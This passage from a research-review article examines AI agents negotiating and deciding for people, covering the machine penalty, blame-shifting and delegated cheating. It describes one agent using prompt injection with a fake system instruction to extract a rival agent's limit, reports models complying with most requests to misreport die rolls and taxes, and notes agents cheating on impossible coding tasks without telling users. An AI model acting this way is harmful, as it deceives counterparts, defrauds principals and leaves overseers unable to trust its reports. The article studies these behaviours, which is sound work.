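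An agent called The Art of the Deal took the opposite approach. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that its prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value even for itself. A more successful agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. Warmth and dominance can work together, because a friendly agent doesn't have to make generous offers.

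Participants who entered both rounds moved in the other direction, on average making their agents less warm and more dominant for the second. They had just seen how their agents did in a negotiation about price alone, which prepared them poorly for the contracts because there was no joint value to create beyond reaching a deal.

These results don't prove that adding warmth to a prompt would improve it. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, and people who write friendly prompts may also write more careful ones. Every agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may partly reflect how that model responds to kindness. But the prompts clearly mattered, as Imas and colleagues also found for car sales. Although the agents all used the same model, their average joint totals in the rental negotiations ranged from 2,708 to 4,891 points.

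### Tactics that only work on machines

One agent, Inject+Voss, did very well at claiming value by using prompt injection, hiding instructions for a language model in text that it reads. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Once the other agent revealed its limit, Inject+Voss responded to any worse offer by asking "how am I supposed to do that?", a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

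A person would hardly fall for this tactic, which takes money from the other principal without increasing the joint gain. Inject+Voss also ranked in the bottom 12% for how its counterparts rated the experience. That may not matter to its principal in a single sale, but it could hurt the principal if the two sides have to deal with each other again.

Careful preparation worked better for both sides. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations had instructions to reason step by step before bargaining. It privately worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and second for the impression it made. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner, NegoMate, also prepared this way.

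Logrolling requires this kind of work. An agent acting for George can't offer Farah a longer lease in return for an early move until it has worked out that the date matters more to him. The success of two agents doesn't prove that preparation was the cause, but preparation is a more plausible source of joint value than warmth, which showed no clear effect once a deal had been reached. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so this instruction probably gives less of an advantage now.

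### Haggling over price alone

The fight over division is easiest to see when price is the only issue. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), most of them at Yale, had five AI models negotiate 15,000 times over the price of items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. All had the same instructions, which recommended opening aggressively and conceding gradually.

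In two-thirds of the negotiations, the buyer was willing to pay more than the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. For these cases, the table shows how often each model reached a deal and how much of the joint surplus it got when it did.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
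| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | about 94% | 50% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

Most pairs reached a deal, so there was little joint surplus left to gain, but the models differed widely in how much of the surplus they claimed. In a sale with $100 of surplus to share, if the seller switches from GPT-4.1 to o3, the average rates imply that the seller's gain rises from about $55 to $74 while the buyer's falls from about $40 to $22. The joint surplus grows by less than 50 cents, so nearly all of the seller's extra gain comes from the buyer.

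A better agent can create more value when it replaces one that often fails to reach a deal. If a buyer switches from Gemini 2.5 Flash to o3, the buyer's expected gain rises by about $25. About $12 of this is new surplus from deals that would otherwise have fallen through, and the rest comes from the seller.

A small change in price can shift a large share of the joint gain. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations. On a $1,000 phone, that is $20, or a fifth of the joint gain if the seller would have accepted as little as $950 and the buyer would have paid up to $1,050.

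As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer because it conceded quickly, and it still reached the fewest deals. This need not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that warm agents reach more deals, because warmth in their competition was about tone and empathy, and an agent like Therapist 2.0 could be warm without conceding much on price. The evidence that an accommodating approach fails also comes from only one model in one role, since Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 95% of its deals as a seller.

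Zhu and colleagues' delegate also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its users earned less than the players who bargained for themselves in the same games. The tasks and prompts differed too much to prove a connection, but a model can be good at finding trades that others will accept and poor at claiming a share for its principal.

In the remaining third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was higher than the most the buyer would pay, so the agents should have walked away. Suppose a seller needs at least $100 for an item that is worth $80 to the buyer. If they agree on $75, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $25, for a joint loss of $20. When o3 was the buyer, 5% of these negotiations ended with the seller's agent accepting a loss, and the rate rose to 11.5% when that agent was GPT-4.1. Two copies of o3 never made such a deal. Bergemann and colleagues think that o3's aggressive bargaining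 pressured weaker agents into giving in. In these cases, the tough delegate not only took a larger share from the other side but also left the two principals together worse off than if they had never negotiated.

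## How people treat someone who is represented by an AI

Zhu and colleagues' chip traders didn't know which offers came from an AI, so they couldn't hold its use against the player it represented. In many other settings, people know when they are dealing with an AI. For example, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* cites evidence that human drivers refuse the right of way to driverless cars more often than to other drivers, so the passenger has to wait even if the car drives well.

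Many experiments have found this effect, called the machine penalty. A survey by March of more than 90 experiments, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, also describes the penalty as a recurring finding, but one that varies with the game and the AI's position in the group.

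People could treat someone differently just because an AI is acting for that person, for several reasons. They may feel less guilty about letting down a machine than a person. They may expect the machine to play differently, perhaps less generously. They may doubt that its moves express anyone's intentions, and so not see a generous offer as a favour to return or a mean one as an insult. Or they may think there is no one on the other side to reward. This last belief is false when the person the AI represents keeps the money, but the other reasons could still apply.

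Guilt about exploiting an AI seems to vary between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025) asked people who had exploited a cooperative AI how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, so the penalty may be smaller in some countries than American experiments suggest.

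### Five games with ChatGPT as the delegate

Dvorak and colleagues tested these reactions with real principals. Their study had 2,905 players and 647 raters, who tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The players took part in the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a coordination game in which two players each choose one of five planets. Both get 5 points if they choose the same planet and 2 points if they don't.

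In two open versions of the experiment, ChatGPT replaced the principal either at random or because the principal chose to delegate. Counterparts made one decision in case they faced a person and another in case they faced ChatGPT. In a third version, the principal could delegate secretly, so the counterpart made a single decision without knowing which of the two they faced. The table shows average behaviour in the two open versions, and every difference in it was statistically significant.

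| Counterpart's behaviour | When the person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest offer they would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Sends points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Points returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
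| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

The trust game helps separate the explanations because the receiver moves last, so expectations about the other side can't affect how much they return. Receivers still returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, which suggests that they cared less about the principal or felt they owed less to someone who hadn't trusted them personally. In a questionnaire, participants also reported less concern for equality when the AI decided (2.99 versus 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4).

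Expectations matter more in the stag hunt. ChatGPT always cooperated, so even a purely selfish counterpart would have done better by cooperating, earning 8 points instead of 5. But participants got no feedback between games, and they rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people. So at least some of the penalty probably came from misjudging how ChatGPT would play.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that people excuse a machine because it means no harm. If they did, they should have accepted lower offers from ChatGPT than from a person, but they asked for slightly more. They also offered ChatGPT less than they offered a person, which is harder to interpret. They may have cared less about fairness, or correctly guessed that ChatGPT would settle for less.

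Nearly half of the participants had already used ChatGPT, but their reactions weren't significantly milder than other participants'. Personalizing ChatGPT didn't help either. Counterparts thought the personalized version matched the principal somewhat better, but still not adequately.

Dvorak and colleagues found no significant reaction to the choice to delegate itself, but their figures leave some doubt. They combined all seven decisions into an index, where higher values mean choices that raise payoffs. In the versions without personalization, the index was 0.69 for a person and 0.65 for ChatGPT when chance decided who played, but 0.71 and 0.63 when the principal chose. The gap doubled partly because counterparts were kinder to principals who could have delegated and didn't. Dvorak and colleagues didn't report a test of this increase, so it may be due to chance.

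### What the reaction costs

In the prisoner's dilemma, the machine penalty mostly moves points from the principal to the counterpart. If the delegate always cooperates, a counterpart who defects instead of cooperating gains 3 points and the principal loses 4, so the pair loses only 1. The fall in cooperation from 56% to 49% therefore lowers the average principal's score by 0.28 points but the average pair's total by only 0.07.

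In the stag hunt, by contrast, a counterpart who defects against a cooperating delegate hurts both players. The counterpart gets 5 points instead of 8 and the principal gets 1 instead of 8, so the pair gets 6 points instead of 16. If counterparts cooperated with ChatGPT 76% of the time, as they did with people, the average pair would get 13.6 points. At the actual rate of 70%, it gets 13.0.

That is still more than the 11.9 points that two people would get if each cooperated 76% of the time. But almost all of the improvement goes to the counterpart, whose average rises from 5.9 to 7.1 points. The principal earns about 5.9 points with or without a delegate, because the reaction to ChatGPT cancels what they would otherwise have gained from a reliable delegate.

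In the trust game, the 2 points a sender can send become 6 for the receiver, so the pair misses out on 4 points whenever the sender holds back. With 62% sending instead of 74%, the average pair loses about half a point. The receiver's delegate can't prevent this by being trustworthy, since it has nothing to return when the sender holds back.

Involving ChatGPT therefore raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, despite people's reaction. In the coordination game, ChatGPT rarely picked the popular planet, and payoffs fell.

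### When there is a person behind the machine

Dvorak and colleagues always had a person receive the delegate's earnings, so they couldn't test whether this mattered. Von Schenk and colleagues tested this by varying what happened to a machine's earnings. Participants made 30 choices between a division that favoured themselves and one that was better for the other side. Some played a dictator game, and others played a reciprocity game in which the other side had first made a kind or unkind move.

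| Who receives the other side's earnings | How often participants shared |
|---|---|
| A person playing for themselves | 30% |
| An uninvolved person, through the machine | 24% |
| The machine's programmer | 24% |
| The machine keeps them | 13% |
| Nobody | 9% |
| Participants get no information | 14% |

Participants treated a human player better than a machine they knew nothing about, but this gap shrank by about two-thirds when the machine represented a person. When participants were ahead, they would give up about £0.53 to raise a human player's earnings by £1, £0.31 to do the same for a person behind a machine, and almost nothing for a machine alone. They also returned kindness through a machine about as much as in direct play, as long as a person benefited.

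von Schenk and colleagues reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 told participants nothing about the machine's earnings. People seem to fill this gap in a way that suits them. Among participants who got no information, 42% believed that nobody received the money. Only 18% believed this in a separate group who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make. Experiments without a stated beneficiary therefore probably exaggerate how badly people would treat someone's delegate.

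However, the people behind von Schenk and colleagues' machines had not chosen to delegate anything to them. It is less clear that calling an AI somebody's delegate helps in actual bargaining. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied this with 2,234 Americans in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but people made every decision and didn't know their own label.

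In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned 18% less per round than the others (£0.725 versus £0.879). They were somewhat less likely to be in the final agreement (83.5% of rounds versus 88.2%), but most of the loss came from smaller shares when they were included. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. The gap narrowed little over ten rounds, although the players behind the AI label were humans playing normally.

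Half of the groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents, and the others read that they might be delegates acting for people. The gap was £0.160 for autonomous agents and £0.148 for delegates. These gaps are similar, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that calling the AI a delegate cuts the gap by about half or makes it considerably larger.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants exactly who would receive the money. Godazgar and colleagues told them whom the AI made decisions for, and some players may not have considered what this meant for the earnings. Concern for the other person also probably matters less when three people compete over 12 points than when one person divides money with a passive recipient.

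Labelling a partner as an AI doesn't always affect cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that when participants got only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels didn't. It is hard to treat one member worse for being an AI if nobody can see what each member did. But a person bargaining through a delegate usually doesn't have this anonymity.

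### An agent that people treated like a person

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether the agent's own conduct could remove the penalty. They recruited 1,152 Chinese students to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners sent each other two messages before each choice. If both cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

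Some students played with other students. The rest played with agents built on GPT-4, whose prompts gave them one of three personas:

- The selfish agent cared only about its own points.
- The cooperative agent wanted to maximize its partner's points as well as its own.
- The fair agent valued fairness and its partner's interests, but put its own interests first.

Students who knew their partners were machines cooperated significantly less with the selfish and cooperative agents than other students did with people. Their cooperation with the fair agent did not differ significantly from cooperation with people. The fair agent mostly cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. The cooperative agent always kept its promises, and the selfish agent usually broke them.

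Simple greed can't explain why students treated the fair agent better than the cooperative one. A student who cooperates gets 70 points instead of 80 if the partner is certain to cooperate, and gives up 30 points if the partner is certain to defect. Students therefore had more to lose by cooperating with the fair agent, which defected now and then, but they cooperated with it more.

Wang and colleagues think the fair agent succeeded because it behaved more like a person, who will cooperate but not unconditionally. Experts who read the agent's reasoning found that it broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Students who played with the fair agent also gave the highest estimates of how often others in their position cooperated. Those who played with the cooperative agent were split, as if some saw its cooperation as something to return and others as something to exploit.

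This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Students gave their estimates after playing, and people often assume that others behave as they do, so cooperating may have produced the belief rather than the reverse. Wang and colleagues also found that cooperation peaked when agents broke a few promises, but they compared three personas that differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't show that a kind agent should break promises.

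The machine penalty may not have disappeared completely, either. Students agreed to cooperate with the fair agent more often than with people, but then broke those agreements more often, so overall cooperation was about the same. With 144 students in each condition, the results are also compatible with a small remaining gap in cooperation, up to about a third of a standard deviation.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the published version of the experiment, doesn't mention anyone the agents represent. Results from von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people would be kinder if each agent represented someone. That person would also have good reason to prefer the fair agent to the cooperative one, since the fair agent gets more cooperation from others and sometimes collects the 80 points for defecting.

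But a principal may not be able to count on this result. Every student in the fair condition met fair agents for ten rounds, so they had time to learn how such agents behave. A supplier who deals with many companies' delegates will also meet selfish ones, and can't easily tell which kind they are facing. A counterpart may also judge a broken promise more harshly when a particular person profits from it, and may hold that person responsible.

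People may also trust a principal less when a delegate behaves well on the principal's behalf than when the principal does so in person. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, found that bots gained less trust than people did by helping others or by punishing those who didn't help. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* links generosity towards machines to whether people think machines can feel, and trust to whether people think machines can act responsibly. The students in Wang and colleagues' study rated the fair agent about equal to a person at acting responsibly but below a person in ability to feel. People might therefore trust a fair delegate more readily than they are generous to it, so the type of game could matter too.

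### Whether to disclose the delegate

Principals may be able to avoid the penalty by not mentioning the AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, counterparts who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as if they faced a person, even though they expected others to delegate often. Their payoff index was 0.71. If they had allowed for the 41% of decisions that principals delegated, and treated those as badly as they treated open delegation, the index would have been about 0.68.

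Part of the difference may arise because counterparts in the open versions had to state separate choices for a person and for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Godazgar and colleagues found something similar in opening offers. Players offered an AI opponent about 0.80 points less than a human one when they faced one of each, but the gap was 0.49 points when both opponents had the same label. A direct comparison therefore seems to enlarge a penalty that exists without it.

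Secrecy also made delegation slightly more common. Principals delegated 38% of their decisions when the counterpart would know and 41% when they wouldn't. The rates varied much more between games than between open and secret delegation:

| Decision | Delegated openly | Delegated secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to trust, in the trust game | 51% | 55% |
| Whether to cooperate, in the stag hunt | 24% | 28% |
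| Average of all decisions | 38% | 41% |

Principals may have foreseen how counterparts would react, but the small change suggests that this wasn't their main concern. Those who delegated also didn't have to write a justification for their decision, so some may have delegated only to avoid that effort.

Older evidence also supports concealing that a partner is a machine, if cooperation is all that matters. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) hid players' identities in repeated games and found that people cooperated with an algorithm about as well as with one another. Mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair when they could exchange messages. For Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent, the shortfall compared with human partners was 0.52 standard deviations when students knew it was a machine, but 0.19 when they knew only that their partner might be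 one. The fair agent's shortfall was small either way, so secrecy could help little.

The case for keeping a delegate secret is that the person penalized for using one may have done nothing wrong. Someone who uses a delegate because they negotiate badly in a second language gets worse terms, even if the delegate makes exactly the offers they would have made. In the stag hunt, the counterpart would also be better off not knowing, because they lose points through their distrust.

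But hiding the delegate works by withholding a fact that would change the counterpart's decision, and the counterpart doesn't always benefit. ChatGPT was not very trustworthy as a receiver in the trust game, so a sender who thought they were trusting a person could end up worse off. The principal decides whether to hide the delegate, and has an interest in hiding it whether or not it is reliable. Since the counterpart can't tell whether the delegate is reliable, the argument that secrecy is for their own good is weak.

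People may also discover that an AI is acting for someone. Dvorak and colleagues' raters usually couldn't identify ChatGPT from its decisions alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated, they were right 56% of the time. Once they could also read its justifications, which were more technical than people's, they did better than chance in four of the five games. The study used an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. Newer models write more naturally, but a long negotiation gives the other side much more to read. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Trust Collides* that people may lose trust if they later feel deceived. None of the people facing ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' study found out during the games, so the results don't include this loss of trust.

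Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, need to be paired with measures that increase trust in AI, such as rigorous independent testing. von Schenk and colleagues suggest telling people who receives the machine's earnings. This should help where people assume that nobody does, but it can't solve the problem completely, because participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study knew that a person would get the money and still treated ChatGPT worse.

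A principal could also disclose the delegate's past behavior. A record of constant cooperation would give even a selfish counterpart a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it might encourage the counterpart to exploit the delegate, as seems to have happened to Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent.

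## Blame, punishment and dishonest instructions

A principal who delegates to an AI may lose out because counterparts treat a machine worse than a person, but may also be able to blame the AI. If the AI makes a stingy offer or tells a lie, other people might punish the principal less than if the principal had done it personally. The principal might also feel less responsible. These effects can occur separately, so a principal who feels less responsible may behave worse and still take the full punishment.

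### Hiring someone to be selfish

Economists first studied delegation with human agents. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, summarize the usual explanation, which is that the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels they are just carrying out orders.

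Bartling and Fischbacher studied whom the victims of an unfair split would punish. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 each to A and Player B and 1 each to the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to choose. One receiver could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the other players. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

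| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it (B available) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die available) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B spared A about 70% of the punishment, and delegating to the die spared A a little over a third. Players took advantage of this, with 56% delegating to B when receivers could punish and only 17% when they couldn't. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When people played ten rounds, receivers didn't become any stricter with those who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

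Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the bad outcome. Based on how players actually behaved, the chance of the unfair split was 39% before anyone moved and 40% after A delegated. B's unfair choice then made it certain, so B caused almost all of the increase. This measure predicted punishment better than receivers' dislike of inequality or their wish to repay unkind intentions. It does less well when A delegates to a die. Under this measure, chance can't be responsible for anything, so A should take all the blame if delegating to the die made the unfair split more likely, but receivers were more lenient toward A.

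Shifting the blame didn't make the receivers worse off, though. When receivers could punish, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split if A had to decide alone, and 39% did if A could delegate. Recipients in Hamman and colleagues' experiment may have done so much worse because the principals hired their agents and could look for one who gave little away, while Player A had to accept whichever B they got.

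### Whether a machine takes the blame

A software delegate makes the choice, as B does, but like the die it has no earnings to lose. Much of A's protection may have come from the presence of B, who also had 9 points and whom an angry receiver could punish instead. If a program makes the unfair choice, the receiver can only punish the principal or punish no one.

Companies try to blame their software. When the airline AirBerlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's ticket prices rose sharply, and Lufthansa said its automated booking system had responded to demand. The public was still outraged, and the head of Germany's competition authority said companies can't hide behind algorithms. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested that claim in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

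In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count towards someone else's pay. Some could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The person whose pay depended on the answers could add or deduct up to 40 units, worth €4, for each possible combination of who had answered and whether the answer was right.

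On average, participants rewarded even failures. Those judging people who could use the algorithm gave an average of 8.53 units when the person had failed and 12.96 when the algorithm had failed (p = 0.041). When the agent was another participant instead, the averages were 7.29 for the person's own failures and 8.26 for the agent's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rewards for success were about the same whoever had produced it.

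Feier and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. The gap was statistically significant in only one of the two groups, which doesn't show that the gaps differ from each other. The difference between them is about 3.5 units, and going by the reported averages and p-values, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Terrucha and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as showing that machines help people avoid punishment more easily than human agents do.

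An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, described in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), suggests the opposite. People could delegate a decision in a trust game to a person or to an algorithm that exactly reproduced how people had played before. Impartial observers rewarded those who delegated to a person more than those who delegated to the algorithm, whatever the outcome. So people may judge someone more harshly or more leniently for delegating to a machine, but neither effect is well established.

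Feier and colleagues' result also concerns honest mistakes. The person who delegated gained nothing when the algorithm got a puzzle wrong, whereas A gained 4 points from an unfair split in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. A supplier who discovers that a buyer's delegate lied about a rival offer is more like the receivers in that experiment, but has no second person to punish, so there is little reason to expect much leniency.

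### Feeling less responsible

Kirchkamp and Strobel measured how responsible people feel in an experiment with 399 participants, who played a dictator game with two options. The equal split gave everyone 5 units, and the selfish one gave the deciders 6 each and the recipient 1. Some people decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the selfish split then went ahead only if both chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose the selfish split as often as people had in an earlier session.

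After choosing, participants rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. People who decided alone rated it 14 points higher than people who shared the decision with another person. People who shared the decision with a computer rated it 2 points lower than those who shared with a person, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 4 points higher. A computer partner therefore seems to give people most of the relief from responsibility that a human partner does.

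Guilt and selfish choices didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. People felt 19 points more responsible for their co-player's earnings when the computer decided for the co-player, which makes sense because the co-player could no longer look after their own interests. An earlier version of the paper, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong effect on felt responsibility where the later version reports none, perhaps because the two versions emphasize different comparisons.

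People may find it easier to shift blame to a language model than to a program that chooses each option as often as people did. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which only carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved it, even though doing so made the experiment take much longer. They gave significantly less than those who didn't, and people who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were more likely to involve it.

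Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so it may not have made anyone less generous. People who already meant to give little may have used it as cover. People classed as prosocial were more likely to involve ChatGPT than those classed as selfish, which weakens this explanation, but even generous people can sometimes prefer to keep the money. Terrucha and Köbis's participants, by contrast, gave more in the dictator game when they delegated to an AI.

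People also use AI to avoid making choices when they have nothing to gain from the outcome. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between two real donations, one of $5 for a mosquito net for one child and one of $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay. Some could pass it to another participant, and others could pass it to an AI. In two experiments with 5,639 people in total, significantly more people delegated when they could pass the choice to an AI.

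Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that delegating is sensible. Participants rated AI as better at moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly when a real donation depended on the choice. They knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they could believe whatever justified delegating. This is good evidence that people want relief from responsibility itself, since nobody would punish them and they would never learn which child or children had benefited.

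Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. A principal who sincerely thinks the agent went too far may therefore be surprised when the other side is less forgiving.

### How a vague goal hides a lie

Köbis and colleagues studied dishonesty, which is easier to measure than blame because the experimenters know the truth. Participants in their die-roll task all saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report therefore paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60. The table shows how many people were completely honest with each method of reporting. The figures for written prompts come from a separate experiment with 390 people.

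| Method | What the participant had to specify | Completely honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each number | 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Written prompt | Instructions in their own words | about 75% |
| Training data | One of three sets of examples | about 50% |
| Goal | A point on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

Suppose Hana wants a few more cents. If she writes rules, she must enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6," which is plainly a lie. If she uses the dial, she only has to turn it some way towards profit. The program then sets a target between 35 and 60, picks rolls at random, and changes them until the total matches. If she stops halfway, the target might be about 47, and the program will misreport several rolls to reach it. Hana gets the extra 12 cents without choosing any false numbers herself, and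 can tell herself that she was balancing two reasonable aims.

Her excuse doesn't depend on her really not knowing what the machine will do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training datasets to a separate group, most correctly predicted what a machine trained on each would do. The dial also traded accuracy for profit, so it was fairly obvious that the extra profit would come from lower accuracy. Relabelling the ends of the dial to mention only profit didn't change the results.

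The 15% figure includes only people who chose the extreme accuracy setting, because Köbis and colleagues counted no one else as honest. Someone who set the dial one notch short of it counted as a partial cheat, as did people who went much further. Between a third and a half of participants chose maximum profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories. Vague goals clearly increased cheating, even if 85% overstates how many people cheated.

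But honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote exact rules, which vagueness can't explain and Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. The drop also seems to conflict with De Melo and colleagues' finding that people act more fairly when they program a machine in advance. In De Melo's games, a principal who thought about the general case had another player to be fair to. The die-roll task has no other player and the money comes from the experimenter, so thinking ahead may just make people notice how much more a different rule would pay.

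Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Participants' behaviour fits this explanation, but the researchers have little direct evidence for it. When they asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, they found no clear pattern. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that people have a moral compass but delegation makes it easier to ignore.

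People didn't seek out an excuse, either. In a second experiment with 801 participants, those offered a delegate could still report the rolls themselves. About half chose to delegate, regardless of the method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more people. Those who chose to delegate cheated about as much as people who had been required to delegate. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, by contrast, the threat of punishment tripled delegation. The results may differ because nobody could punish a false die roll.

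Written prompts can be exact or vague, and some participants took advantage of this. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." Independent readers thought that a quarter of the prompts asked for partial cheating, while only about a tenth of principals said they had intended it. Either the readers were too suspicious or some principals did not admit what they were hinting at.

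Köbis and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory. A tool for writing customer reviews turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims, so a user could get a convincing lie about a product without making one up. The US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the tool over the false claims.

### Human agents often refuse

When people made their requests in words, they asked machines for about as much die-roll cheating as they asked of human agents. But GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests for full cheating, while human agents complied with only 42%, even though they could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted.

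Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so hiding income hurt a charity that most participants supported. This time, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%. The next table shows what agents did when the principal wanted to declare nothing.

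| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

Human and machine agents were equally likely to declare all of the income. People who cheated usually still declared some of it, while machines that cheated nearly always declared none. So in this task, conscience mainly limited the size of people's lies, and a principal who replaces a human agent with a machine loses that limit.

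A principal may also look for an agent willing to cheat. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. This supports the suspicion that hiring agents made the principals in Hamman and colleagues' study so stingy. If buyers can compare delegates by results, a developer whose product refuses to cheat may lose customers to one whose product will.

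The compliance rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to any particular model now. Even those models varied. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% in a later round of tests. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cites tests by Ozer and Nti in which cheating on impossible coding tasks ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The agents often recognized the conflict but didn't tell the user. Nobody had asked them to lie, so this is a different failing, but the results show that one model's honesty is a poor predictor of another's.

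### Warnings that worked, and where they had to go

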